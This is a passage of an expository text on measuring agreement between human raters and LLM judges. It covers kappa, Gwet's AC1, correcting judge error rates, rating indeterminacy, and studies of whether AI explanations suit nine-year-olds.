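The correlations in the readability tests measured agreement on order, but a pass rate also depends on the score each judge requires for a pass. A judge that scores every answer lower than the human raters do, by the same amount each time, still correlates perfectly with them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges of factual answers. The scores of 36 models correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average of three human raters. Nine of those 36 failed a second test, which measured how often a judge gave the same score as a person, after correcting for chance agreement.

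### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of responses on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose a teacher and a parent grade 100 explanations written for nine-year-olds. The teacher passes 60, the parent passes 70, and they give the same verdict on 80, so their agreement is 0.80. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two raters who decided by tossing coins would agree about half the time.

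Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, then divides by the largest value that the subtraction could leave:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For a yes-or-no question, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two raters' pass rates. Here that gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so kappa is 0.26 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

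Papers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary. Other researchers use different ones. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, treat anything below 0.4 as a sign of discordance, including a kappa of 0.35, which Landis and Koch would call fair agreement. Neither label shows whether a benchmark built on verdicts with that level of agreement would rank models correctly.

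### More raters, missing verdicts and rating scales

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who use unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels by counting how many pairs of raters agree on each response and estimating chance agreement from the panel's pooled verdicts.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated even when raters skipped some responses, and it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 3 and 4. When the data are complete, alpha and Fleiss' kappa often give similar values. Han and colleagues calculated both for their human labels, weighting larger disagreements more heavily, and got 0.79 each time.

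The intraclass correlation is meant for numerical ratings. It is the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. Suppose the teacher rates four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the parent rates the same answers 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but their percentage agreement is 0 and their unweighted kappa is −0.23. The intraclass correlation falls in between. The variance between answers is 1.67 and the variance between the two raters is 0.50, so it comes to 1.67 ÷ 2.17, or 0.77. (Some versions ignore constant differences between raters and would give 1 here, so a paper should name the version it used.)

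| Statistic | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | As a first look, always next to a chance-corrected figure |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories such as yes and no |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters, categories, the same number of verdicts on each response |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, categories or scales, some verdicts missing |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings, such as 1 to 5 |
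| Gwet's AC1 | Categories, when one verdict is much more common than the others |

### High agreement, negative kappa

The last row of the table is there because kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most responses. Suppose both raters say yes to 90 of 100 responses, only the first says yes to another five, and only the second says yes to the remaining five. They agree on 90%, and each has a pass rate of 95%. Chance agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly higher than their actual agreement, so kappa is −0.005 ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05.

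If both raters instead say yes to 45 responses and no to 45, and split the other ten as before, agreement is again 0.90. But each rater now passes half of the responses, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. The same number of disagreements gives a kappa near zero in the first case and a high one in the second, which statisticians call the kappa paradox.

The paradox affects instruction-following benchmarks because strong models meet most constraints. Zec and colleagues calculate that it starts to appear when one verdict exceeds about 60% of the total, and GPT-4 already followed over 80% of IFEval's instructions in 2023. As models improve, the kappa between graders can fall even if the graders are as careful as before. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha don't help, since both are also about −0.05 in the example where nearly everything passes.

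Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance differently. For two categories, with π as the average pass rate of the raters:

> AC1 = (observed agreement − 2π(1 − π)) ÷ (1 − 2π(1 − π))

In the lopsided example, AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is 0.805 ÷ 0.905, or about 0.89. In the balanced example, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Gwet objects to kappa because its chance term can rise almost to 1, when agreement by chance should never exceed one half, which is the maximum for AC1's chance term.

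AC1 assumes that a lopsided pass rate comes from the responses and not from the raters' habits. If two raters never read the responses and each said yes at random 95% of the time, they would agree on about 90.5% of them. Kappa would correctly be 0, but AC1 would be about 0.90.

Zec and colleagues recommend using AC1 in every case, but their data are a reason for caution. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials, including by whether each had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals. On this question, the evaluators were unanimous for 84.2% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. The low kappa looks misleading, but its confidence interval ran from −1 to 1, so it was closer to uninformative than to evidence of disagreement.

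For another question, evaluators judged which of three designs a trial had used, and their agreement was 0.230 by kappa and 0.781 by AC1. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the rarer designs and so tended to choose the common one. Here the low kappa reflected a real weakness that AC1 mostly obscured.

It seems better to publish the full table of counts, or at least the agreement on each verdict separately. In the lopsided example, the other rater matched 95% of the yes verdicts and none of the no verdicts, so the raters have not shown any shared ability to spot a failure. The verbal labels do not help either. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports that one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for the same diagnoses. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement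 in radiological studies* warns that the Landis and Koch scale is not appropriate for AC1.

### How a judge's errors reach the score

An agreement statistic combines all of a judge's errors into one number, but a benchmark score depends on whether those errors wrongly pass or wrongly fail responses. A judge that passes every response catches no violations, yet its agreement with a human rater who passes 95% of the responses is 0.95, and its AC1 is about 0.95.

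Two numbers describe a yes-or-no judge more usefully. Let s be the share of compliant responses that it passes, and f the share of violating responses that it passes, which is its rate of false passes. (Medical statisticians call s the sensitivity of a test and 1 − f its specificity.) If a model truly complies in a share p of cases, the judge will report

> observed pass rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

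Suppose a judge passes 95% of the responses that comply (s = 0.95) and 40% of those that don't (f = 0.40), and it grades two models that truly comply 80% and 70% of the time. The first model's score is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 84%. The second model's is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 78.5%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the models has shrunk from 10 points to 5.5. With this judge, the measured gap is always the true gap multiplied by s − f, here 0.55, because scores range only from 40%, for a model that never complies, to 95%, for one that always does.

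The judge overrates only models whose true pass rate is below about 89%, and it underrates models above that level. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error changes direction at a true pass rate of f ÷ (f + 1 − s), which gives the 89% figure for this judge. The same judge could therefore score last year's models too high and this year's too low.

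A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose each model answers its own set of 200 prompts. The standard error is the typical amount by which the gap would vary if the evaluator drew different prompts. With perfect grading, the standard error is 4.3 points, so the true gap of 10 points is about 2.3 standard errors, and most researchers would accept it as real. With this judge, the gap is 5.5 points and the standard error is 3.9, so the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, which few would accept. The evaluator would need about 540 prompts per model to reach 2.3 standard errors with this judge.

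So far the judge has made the same kinds of error for both models, so the ranking has stayed correct. But suppose the weaker model tends to write like answer B, with confident scientific vocabulary, and the judge passes 80% of its unsuitable explanations. The weaker model's score becomes 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 90.5%, above the better model's 84%. The ranking reverses when f for the weaker model exceeds about 0.58. Using more prompts makes the wrong ranking look more certain, because it shrinks the standard error but does not correct the gap. With 200 prompts per model the false lead is about 2 standard errors, and with 2,000 it is about 6.

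### Correcting the score

If an evaluator knows s and f, the true pass rate follows from a little algebra. Expanding the formula gives observed = f + (s − f) × p, and solving for p gives

> p = (observed − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the first model, the correction gives (0.84 − 0.40) ÷ 0.55 = 0.80, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. To estimate s and f, the evaluator has people label a calibration set of responses and compares the judge's verdicts with their labels.

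The correction restores the gap of 10 points between the two models but not the lost precision. Dividing by 0.55 enlarges the sampling error along with the gap, so the difference is still only 1.4 standard errors. Uncertainty about s and f then adds to this. According to Lee and colleagues, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

> [ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] ÷ (s − f)²

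where o is the observed pass rate, n is the number of test responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of violating and compliant responses in the calibration set. The first term comes from the test responses and the other two come from the calibration set. Dividing by (s − f)² makes all three much larger if the judge is poor.

With 200 test responses and 100 calibration responses of each kind, the first model's corrected score of 80% has a standard error of 6.0 points. If the people who labelled the calibration responses had instead graded 200 of the model's test responses, the standard error would have been 2.8 points without a judge. Unlimited test responses would reduce the corrected score's standard error only to 3.6 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising compliance and violation must get at least 85% of each right before the correction can beat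 simple human grading with the same number of labels. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The correction is more attractive if the evaluator can label one calibration set and reuse it for every later model. Lee and colleagues point out that this works even when the new model complies more or less often than the old one, provided that s and f stay the same. That condition fails in the example where the weaker model writes like answer B. Correcting the weaker model's 90.5% with the f of 0.40 measured on the other model gives (0.905 − 0.40) ÷ 0.55, or about 92%. The better model's corrected score is 80%, so the correction widens the weaker model's false lead from 6.5 points to about 12.

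In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded two smaller models' answers to exam questions with known solutions. In biology, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table shows how many percentage points ahead or behind each method placed Gemma 3 12B.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
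|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with one shared s and f | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate s and f for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods excluded zero, so a reader who trusted them would have been confident of the wrong winner. The judges could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. With Mistral Large as the judge, s − f was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Measuring s and f separately for each model removed the false confidence, but Mistral Large's interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

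Fiedler also tried a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust them. It gives the verdicts little weight if the judge is poor. In biology, PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but estimated the gap between them at about 14 points, nearly three times the true gap.

Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model, and the difference between the models' values, before trusting any corrected comparison. These checks detect the biology failure but may miss a milder one. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in s − f included zero for both judges. The raw verdicts still put Gemma 3 about 4 points behind, and the shared correction put it 6 to 9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. This case study of two models and a few subjects shows that a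 correction can enlarge the error it was meant to remove, but not how often rankings reverse.

Fiedler could detect these failures because the exam questions came with an answer key. An explanation for a nine-year-old has no answer key, so s and f can only be estimated from human labels. If the labeling panel is too lenient, the corrected score will be too high.

### What averaging removes

Scores also vary depending on which prompts, judge and run the evaluator happened to use. Statisticians separate these sources by splitting the variance of the verdicts into parts. An item here is one response to one prompt.

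- **Items** differ because some responses suit their readers and others don't.
- **Judges** differ in overall strictness.
- **Item-by-judge interaction** is disagreement about particular responses. For example, one judge might be stricter than another in general but more forgiving of answer B.
- **Repeated runs** differ because the same judge can change its verdict on the same response.

If j judges each grade all n responses r times, and the parts are independent, the variance of the average score is

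> V(item)/n + V(judge)/j + V(interaction)/(n × j) + V(run)/(n × j × r)

The denominators show what each kind of averaging can do.

| Part of the variance | More prompts | More judges | More runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | shrinks | no effect | no effect |
| Judges | no effect | shrinks | no effect |
| Item-by-judge interaction | shrinks | shrinks | no effect |
| Repeated runs | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |

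As an invented example, suppose a model has a pass rate of 80% and the four parts are 0.09, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02, in the order of the table. The judge part is the smallest, but it means that judges' overall pass rates typically differ from their average by 10 points. With 200 prompts, one judge and one run, the standard error of the score is 10.4 points. Running the judge ten times reduces it only to 10.3, and using 2,000 prompts instead reduces it only to 10.0, but using three judges reduces it to 6.2.

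A judge's strictness matters less when an evaluator only wants to compare two models, because a judge that is harsh to both leaves the gap between their scores roughly unchanged. But a judge may also favour one of the models, which adds another source of error to the comparison. This bias reversed the ranking when f was 0.80 for the weaker model alone. Using more prompts or runs doesn't reduce it, and using more judges reduces it only if they favour different models.

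A bias that every judge on the panel shares won't appear in this split at all, because the split describes only differences between verdicts.

### When there is no single true label

Lee and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume human raters agree, or that some fixed procedure has settled their disagreements. This assumption is harmless for a word limit, but it removes most of the problem in the nine-year-old example. The definitions of s and f divide responses into compliant and violating ones, and the teacher and the parent would classify answer B differently.

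In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study rating indeterminacy, which occurs when a criterion has several valid interpretations, so that a rater may find more than one verdict reasonable. Most evaluations use forced choice, in which the rater must pick one verdict. With a response set, the rater instead ticks every verdict that seems reasonable. A rater who thinks answer B would suit some nine-year-olds but not others could tick both yes and no.

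Forced choice loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose 100 people grade answer B and 60 say yes. Perhaps those 60 are sure it is suitable and the other 40 are sure it isn't. Or perhaps 20 are sure it is suitable and the other 80 find both verdicts reasonable, half of whom happen to choose yes. The totals are identical, but in the second case nobody thinks the answer clearly fails. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying response sets only if the task is fully specified. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both verdicts seem reasonable.

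The loss also affects s and f. For example, a judge might grade 100 explanations, of which 60 are clearly suitable for a nine-year-old, 10 are clearly unsuitable, and 30 could go either way. If it grades all the clear cases correctly and passes the 30 doubtful ones, its observed pass rate is 90%. If the human raters are cautious and fail the doubtful ones, the labels contain 40 violations, of which the judge passed 30. Its f is then 0.75, and the correction gives a "true" pass rate of (0.90 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25 = 60%. If the raters are generous and pass the doubtful ones, f is 0 and the "true" pass rate is 90%. The judge and the raters' opinions of the explanations are the same in both cases, so the corrected rates differ only because the raters handled the doubtful cases differently when they had to choose.

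Guerdan and colleagues show that this can lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge. Across 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the usual procedure of comparing forced choices sometimes selected judges that performed much worse than those selected with response sets. The difference was 31% in the worst case.

Their earlier simulations suggest why. Which judge ranked highest depended more on the tendency of people and judges to resolve doubtful cases in opposite directions than on occasional lapses of attention by human raters. The lapses had a fairly small effect because they affected the human side of every comparison equally. The simulations also suggest that clear response options can save labour, since one rating per response on a fully specified task selected judges about as well as three on an underspecified one. These results depend on simplifying assumptions, including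 that all raters make errors at the same rate and resolve doubtful cases in the same way.

To turn response sets into a pass rate, the evaluator still has to choose what share of raters must find "yes" reasonable before a response counts as compliant. Guerdan and colleagues describe that cut-off as a matter of policy. If the teacher and the parent are both certain, each would tick a single box, and the response sets would record their disagreement without settling it. Response sets do separate such disagreements from cases in which raters had no firm view, while a majority vote doesn't distinguish between the two.

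*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) questions the human labels more generally. It examines four assumptions about LLM judges: that they can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. Researchers usually defend the first by showing that a judge's scores correlate with human scores. Measurement theorists call such agreement between a new measure and an established one convergent validity. This evidence is only as good as the established measure, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human evaluation of generated text has often been too inconsistent to serve as one.

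Their main example is SummEval, a collection of news summaries that many researchers use to validate judges. Its human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side, with instructions to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Later studies also asked LLM judges to assess "fluency", but one used a scale of 1 to 3 with its own definition, another used 1 to 100, and a third gave no definition and asked for a choice between two summaries or a score out of 10. A high correlation in any of these studies would show that the judge's scores tracked something in the human scores, but not that both measured the same quality.

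A judge may be grading a different quality from the one it was asked about. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which LLM judges confused criteria such as fluency and relevance, or applied their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. For example, a judge asked whether an answer suits a nine-year-old might be grading how well written it is. If most of the well-written answers in the validation set also suit children, the judge's grades will match the labels there, but it will wrongly pass a well-written page about immunology that is too hard for a child.

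*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper, and Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that its literature review is selective. It shows that validation by correlation can fail, but doesn't measure how often. Concluding that imperfect labels are worthless also seems too pessimistic. If several teachers independently grade the same explanations and a judge agrees with the majority far more often than chance, the judge has probably learned something about what teachers look for.

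Evaluators could also check whether the grades predict how well a class of children answers questions about the text, which measurement theorists call predictive validity. This would show whether a panel and a judge share the same wrong idea of what children can follow, though s and f would still depend on the pass mark someone chose.

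## What human raters agree and disagree about

For a constraint such as "suitable for a nine-year-old", the human label is usually an adult's guess about another reader. Belem and colleagues tested readability formulas on GPT-4 explanations that had labels of this kind. The labels came from *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), which reports two studies. In one, participants played an educator and decided which readers an explanation would suit. In the other, participants judged the explanations for themselves.

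### Raters in the role of an educator

Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 400 questions, such as why people have different blood types. It answered each question three times, once each for readers with an elementary-school, a high-school and a graduate education. Three raters read each answer without knowing its intended level and chose one of the three levels, and the majority choice became the label.

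The raters' label matched the intended level for about 50% of the explanations. Random guessing would match about 33%, and so would labeling every explanation high-school level, which is the label the raters gave to most of them.

For comparison, raters also judged explanations for 40 questions that the researchers had collected from the web, and their labels matched the intended level 79% of the time. The elementary explanations came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, the high-school ones from blogs and pages for lay readers, and the graduate ones from research papers. So raters can tell the levels apart when the texts differ enough. But the comparison is not quite fair, because forum posts and journal articles differ in style as well as difficulty. GPT-4 had tended to add phrases such as "playing in the park" to its elementary explanations, and the researchers' prompt told it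 to leave out ornamental words.

Joshi and colleagues do not appear to report a kappa or similar coefficient for the three raters, and a majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. If each rater independently picked the right level 70% of the time and each of the two wrong levels 15% of the time, at least two of the three would be right about 78% of the time, close to the 79% in the study. But any two raters would agree on only about 54% of the explanations (0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15²), a kappa of about 0.30.

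The raters' comments suggest that they disagreed about how much technical terms matter when the writing is otherwise simple. GPT-4's elementary explanation of blood types mentions molecules called antigens on the surface of red blood cells. One rater called its wording and sentence structure simple, while another pointed to "molecules" and "antigens" as more advanced terms. The majority chose high school. The teacher and the parent disagree in much the same way about "antibodies" in answer B.

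Raters may have judged the question as well as the answer. The explanations for high-school or graduate readers that were labelled elementary tended to answer questions that resembled posts on Explain Like I'm Five. Joshi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 oversimplifies when a question resembles ones that people usually answer simply. But a rater who thinks of "why do we see colours?" as a child's question might also give any answer to it a lower level. Oh and colleagues saw a related effect in their surveys, where adults found the answers for young pupils more comprehensible when the questions came from school science for those grades than from Google searches.

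### Learners judging for themselves

The second study used 40 questions and included only GPT-4 explanations that the first study had placed at the intended level. Joshi and colleagues recruited adults with no formal qualifications, adults with a high-school education, and graduates in physics and psychology. Five people from each group responded to each question.

Each participant started with an explanation at a random level of difficulty and said whether it introduced a concept they hadn't known. If it didn't, they got a harder explanation. If it did, they said whether the new concept connected to something they already knew. If it connected, the explanation counted as informative; otherwise, they got an easier one.

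By this measure, GPT-4's explanations did about 20% worse, in relative terms, than explanations from the web. They did worst with graduates. For physics graduates, only 19% of the questions had an informative GPT-4 explanation at their own level. People without formal qualifications often found GPT-4's explanations informative, so the 20% figure reflects the experience of advanced readers more than that of beginners.

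Joshi and colleagues took no majority vote in this study, because people with the same schooling know different things. In the first study, a vote had removed this kind of variation. The learners' verdicts have a weakness, since a person can feel that a new idea fits what they know and still misunderstand it.

### Adults standing in for children

Neither study involved a child. The instructions for the first study said that elementary education covers material up to about fourth grade, the grade most nine-year-olds are in. But they described a person with that education as an adult with practical skills beyond a child's understanding. The GPT-4 prompt similarly described the user as someone who "holds a basic american elementary school education". In the second study, the participants without qualifications had each completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks on the recruitment website, so they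 had plenty of practice reading instructions.

An adult who left school early and a nine-year-old need different explanations of vaccines. The adult has probably had several vaccines and may have taken children to be vaccinated, while the child may read better but know much less about illness. The 50% match rate therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-4 writes for children, or how well adults recognise a text that suits a child.

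Joshi and colleagues also used an old model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and people have rated later models highly. In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), judges rated how well explanations and analogies fitted the student's level. The averages were 4.66 for ChatGPT, 4.54 for Gemini and 4.36 for DeepSeek, apparently out of 5. These ratings suggest that newer models do well, but checking whether a text fits a known level is easier than working out the level from the text, and the ratings can't be converted into a match rate to compare with the 50%.

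### Evidence from children and teachers

Murgia, Pera and colleagues (2023), in *Children on ChatGPT Readability in an Educational Context*, collected feedback on ChatGPT's answers from 9- and 10-year-olds in three fourth-grade classrooms. They concluded that ChatGPT could adapt its answers to fourth grade but still needed to make them more readable. The study was preliminary and used an early version of ChatGPT.

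In Romania, Chindris and Chitez surveyed primary-school pupils about AI-simplified texts. They reported that 40.9% of the pupils found the words "very easy" and 90.5% found the visual aids helpful, percentages that would fit a group of just 21 or 22 children. The researchers also noted that the simplified texts lost some narrative depth, which a question about easy words would not detect.

A comprehension test measures what readers understood without relying on their own judgment of it. In a Google study, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), participants read either original texts or versions simplified by a language model, assigned at random, and then answered multiple-choice questions. Those who read the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher, and the gain persisted when they could not look back at the text. They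 also rated the reading 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale.

According to Shanahan on Literacy's *AI and Reading Comprehension*, studies have usually found that splitting sentences and replacing hard words does not improve comprehension. In some studies, children understood texts better after researchers revised them in ways that raised their difficulty scores on readability formulas.

The most useful study for this purpose would ask adults to predict how well children of about 8 to 11 will understand a model's explanations, then test the children, but no such study is well known. The closest evidence comes from *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), which compared teachers' ratings of AI feedback on English learners' essays with the learners' own reactions. Teachers gave an average rating of 4.12 to feedback the learners liked and 3.83 to feedback they disliked, a difference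 that was not statistically significant (p = 0.0625). The teachers' yes-or-no verdicts, which included whether a learner could understand the feedback, also had no significant relationship with likes or dislikes. The teachers' ratings were at best a weak guide to how learners reacted, though the study may have missed a small effect, and a like is a poor measure of understanding.

### How much raters agree

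Agreement among raters varies widely with the question they are asked. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026), people sorted stories by genre, style (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and tone (humorous, sombre or neutral). *CLARA* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked early-childhood educators to choose from a fixed list the abilities a child needs to understand a story, such as causal reasoning or empathy.

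Other raters had less guidance. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays by students and language models. For *EduAdapt*, three reviewers with experience in educational content scored 1,000 science questions and answers on five criteria, including language and fit to the grade level. The teachers in the feedback study judged whether a learner at a stated level of English could understand each comment.

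| What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Genre, style and tone of stories | 91.6%, not corrected for chance |
| Abilities that a children's story requires | Cohen's kappa 0.76 |
| Organisation of essays | intraclass correlation 0.62 for one reader, 0.83 for the average of three |
| Content of essays | intraclass correlation about 0.36 for one reader, 0.62 for the average of three |
| Science questions and answers, grades 9–12 | Fleiss' kappa 0.86 |
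| Science questions and answers, grades 1–2 | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 |
| Feedback comprehensible to upper-intermediate learners | Krippendorff's alpha 0.39 |
| Feedback comprehensible to intermediate learners | Krippendorff's alpha 0.17 |
| Feedback comprehensible to elementary learners | Krippendorff's alpha −0.18 |

(The single-reader figure for content follows from the three-reader figure by the standard formula for averaged ratings.)

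The statistics differ between rows, so small gaps mean little. But raters clearly can agree about tone and style when they choose between a few defined categories. Tone constraints are usually vaguer, and it is harder to settle whether an email is friendly enough than whether a story is humorous or sombre. The essay readers had to judge degrees of quality, and their agreement on creativity and on how natural the Korean sounded was low even when all three scores were averaged.

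Raters also agreed less when judging text for less advanced readers, both in the feedback study and in *EduAdapt*. Adults may find it harder to imagine what a beginner can follow. The kappa paradox probably doesn't explain this pattern in the feedback study. The teachers called every comment comprehensible for the most advanced learners, so "yes" was presumably more common at higher levels. The paradox would then have lowered alpha at those levels, but alpha rose.

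The *EduAdapt* figures should be read with some caution. For grades 1 and 2, the three reviewers' average marks were 7.18, 7.71 and 8.19 out of 10, so one reviewer averaged a full point higher than another. A kappa of 0.67 would be surprising with such marks if a 7 and an 8 counted as disagreement, so the marks may have been grouped before kappa was calculated.

Professionals don't always assign the same label either. In Yin and colleagues' study, educators chose the same age group as the publisher for 68% of the stories and came within one age group for 89%. Educators also reviewed 30 stories for which the publisher's age label conflicted with an estimate based on GPT-4o's annotations. They preferred the estimate in 61% of cases and the publisher's label in 19%, and found both reasonable in 20%.

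### Why raters disagree

Suppose the parent, the teacher and a librarian grade whether answer B suits a nine-year-old, and only the teacher fails it. The teacher may have skimmed the text and missed the definition of antibodies. Or the guidelines may not have said whether the child reads alone or with an adult, and the teacher assumed alone. The teacher may know from experience that few pupils would follow the part about memory cells. Or all three may expect the same pupils to struggle, but only the teacher thinks this makes the answer unsuitable. The teacher's label is "no" in every case, so it doesn't show whether the cause was inattention, an unclear guideline, expertise or values.

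Unclear guidelines can cause a lot of disagreement even among careful raters. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two annotators graded language models' answers to riddles. Their kappa was 0.80 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.31 to 0.41 on which of 13 response types it fit, depending on how strictly the researchers counted partial credit. *CulturalRiddles* attributes the disagreement mostly to guidelines that left room for interpretation, for example about when an answer deserved partial credit. Carelessness is less likely to be the cause, because the same annotators agreed well about correctness.

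Training doesn't necessarily prevent disagreement. The annotators in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussions. The researchers still found that the guidelines needed to state whether to label implied evaluations as well as explicit ones. They also noted that none of the annotators was a native speaker of English, and that several labels could be plausible for the same passage. Unclear instructions, limited expertise and real ambiguity may therefore all have contributed to the disagreement.

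*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers indirect evidence against inattention as the main cause of disagreement. For texts labelled by three people, it compared the third person's label with the labels of 13 language models, separating texts on which the other two people agreed from those on which they disagreed. In the more reliable datasets, the models matched the third person about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. If people disagreed only because of random lapses, a split between two of them would not indicate how hard the text was for anyone else. The drop suggests that the difficulty lay in the texts or the instructions, though it doesn't show which.

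*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators also disagree widely on individual items, which comparing only a few models can hide. If teachers failed answer B and parents passed it, the two groups might still rank three models in the same order. But a developer deciding whether to show answer B to a child would get opposite advice from them. Hiring experts may not help, since *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as part of the problem to be explained.

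None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes to disagreement about tone or audience. An evaluator could estimate this roughly by collecting verdicts in stages. Raters would first grade the same answers twice, some weeks apart, and any changes would mostly reflect lapses or indecision. They would grade the answers again after the evaluator specified the child's reading level and the pass mark, and any rise in agreement would show how much the guidelines had mattered. They would grade them a final time after seeing a class's results on a comprehension test, and any remaining disagreement would probably reflect different values.

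### A single label or a distribution

Many researchers treat disagreement as an error to resolve. In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025), two experienced tutors trained together until they agreed well enough, then rated lessons independently with a kappa of 0.72. They settled the remaining differences in a discussion with a third tutor. In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026), five experts first rated 14 children's stories and discussed their disagreements to set common standards, then rated the full set independently.

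Others argue that disagreement is information worth keeping. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that it can reflect different values and interpretations. It occurs even in tasks that look objective, such as labelling parts of speech, because language is ambiguous. On this view, a dataset should keep the share of raters who gave each verdict (the label distribution), because a majority vote can erase real differences between people.

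Two of the three raters passed answer B, so a majority vote gives it a pass, the same label answer A would get if all three raters passed it. A model that always wrote like answer B would score 100% on the audience item even if the teacher rejected every answer.

The majority label could also easily change if a second benchmark used new raters. Suppose 60% of all potential raters would pass answer B. A panel of three will then pass it with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, and two separate panels will give it opposite labels about 46% of the time.

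A discussion might produce a better label than a vote, which would discard the teacher's verdict. The teacher, the only rater who noticed that answer B never explains what a cell is, could point this out, and the other two might change their minds. But the teacher might also give in to end the argument, and the label would then look unanimous even though nobody had shown that the objection was wrong.

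If the benchmark keeps the distribution of ratings, it records that two-thirds of the raters passed answer B. This preserves the teacher's objection along with any mistakes the raters made. If the teacher failed the answer only because they overlooked a definition, the dissent reflects careless reading rather than a different view of what suits a child.

Three raters are also far too few to estimate how opinion divides. With two passes out of three, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all raters who would pass answer B runs from about 9% to 99%. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take close to 100 raters for a single answer, more than most benchmarks could recruit for thousands of responses. A language model could try to predict the distribution instead, but *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* found that models trained to reason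 on problems with checkable answers were significantly worse at predicting disagreement when human opinions varied widely.

A developer also has to choose a cut-off for the distribution before deciding whether to show answer B to the child. If each rater had to pick one verdict, the distribution doesn't show how sure they were.

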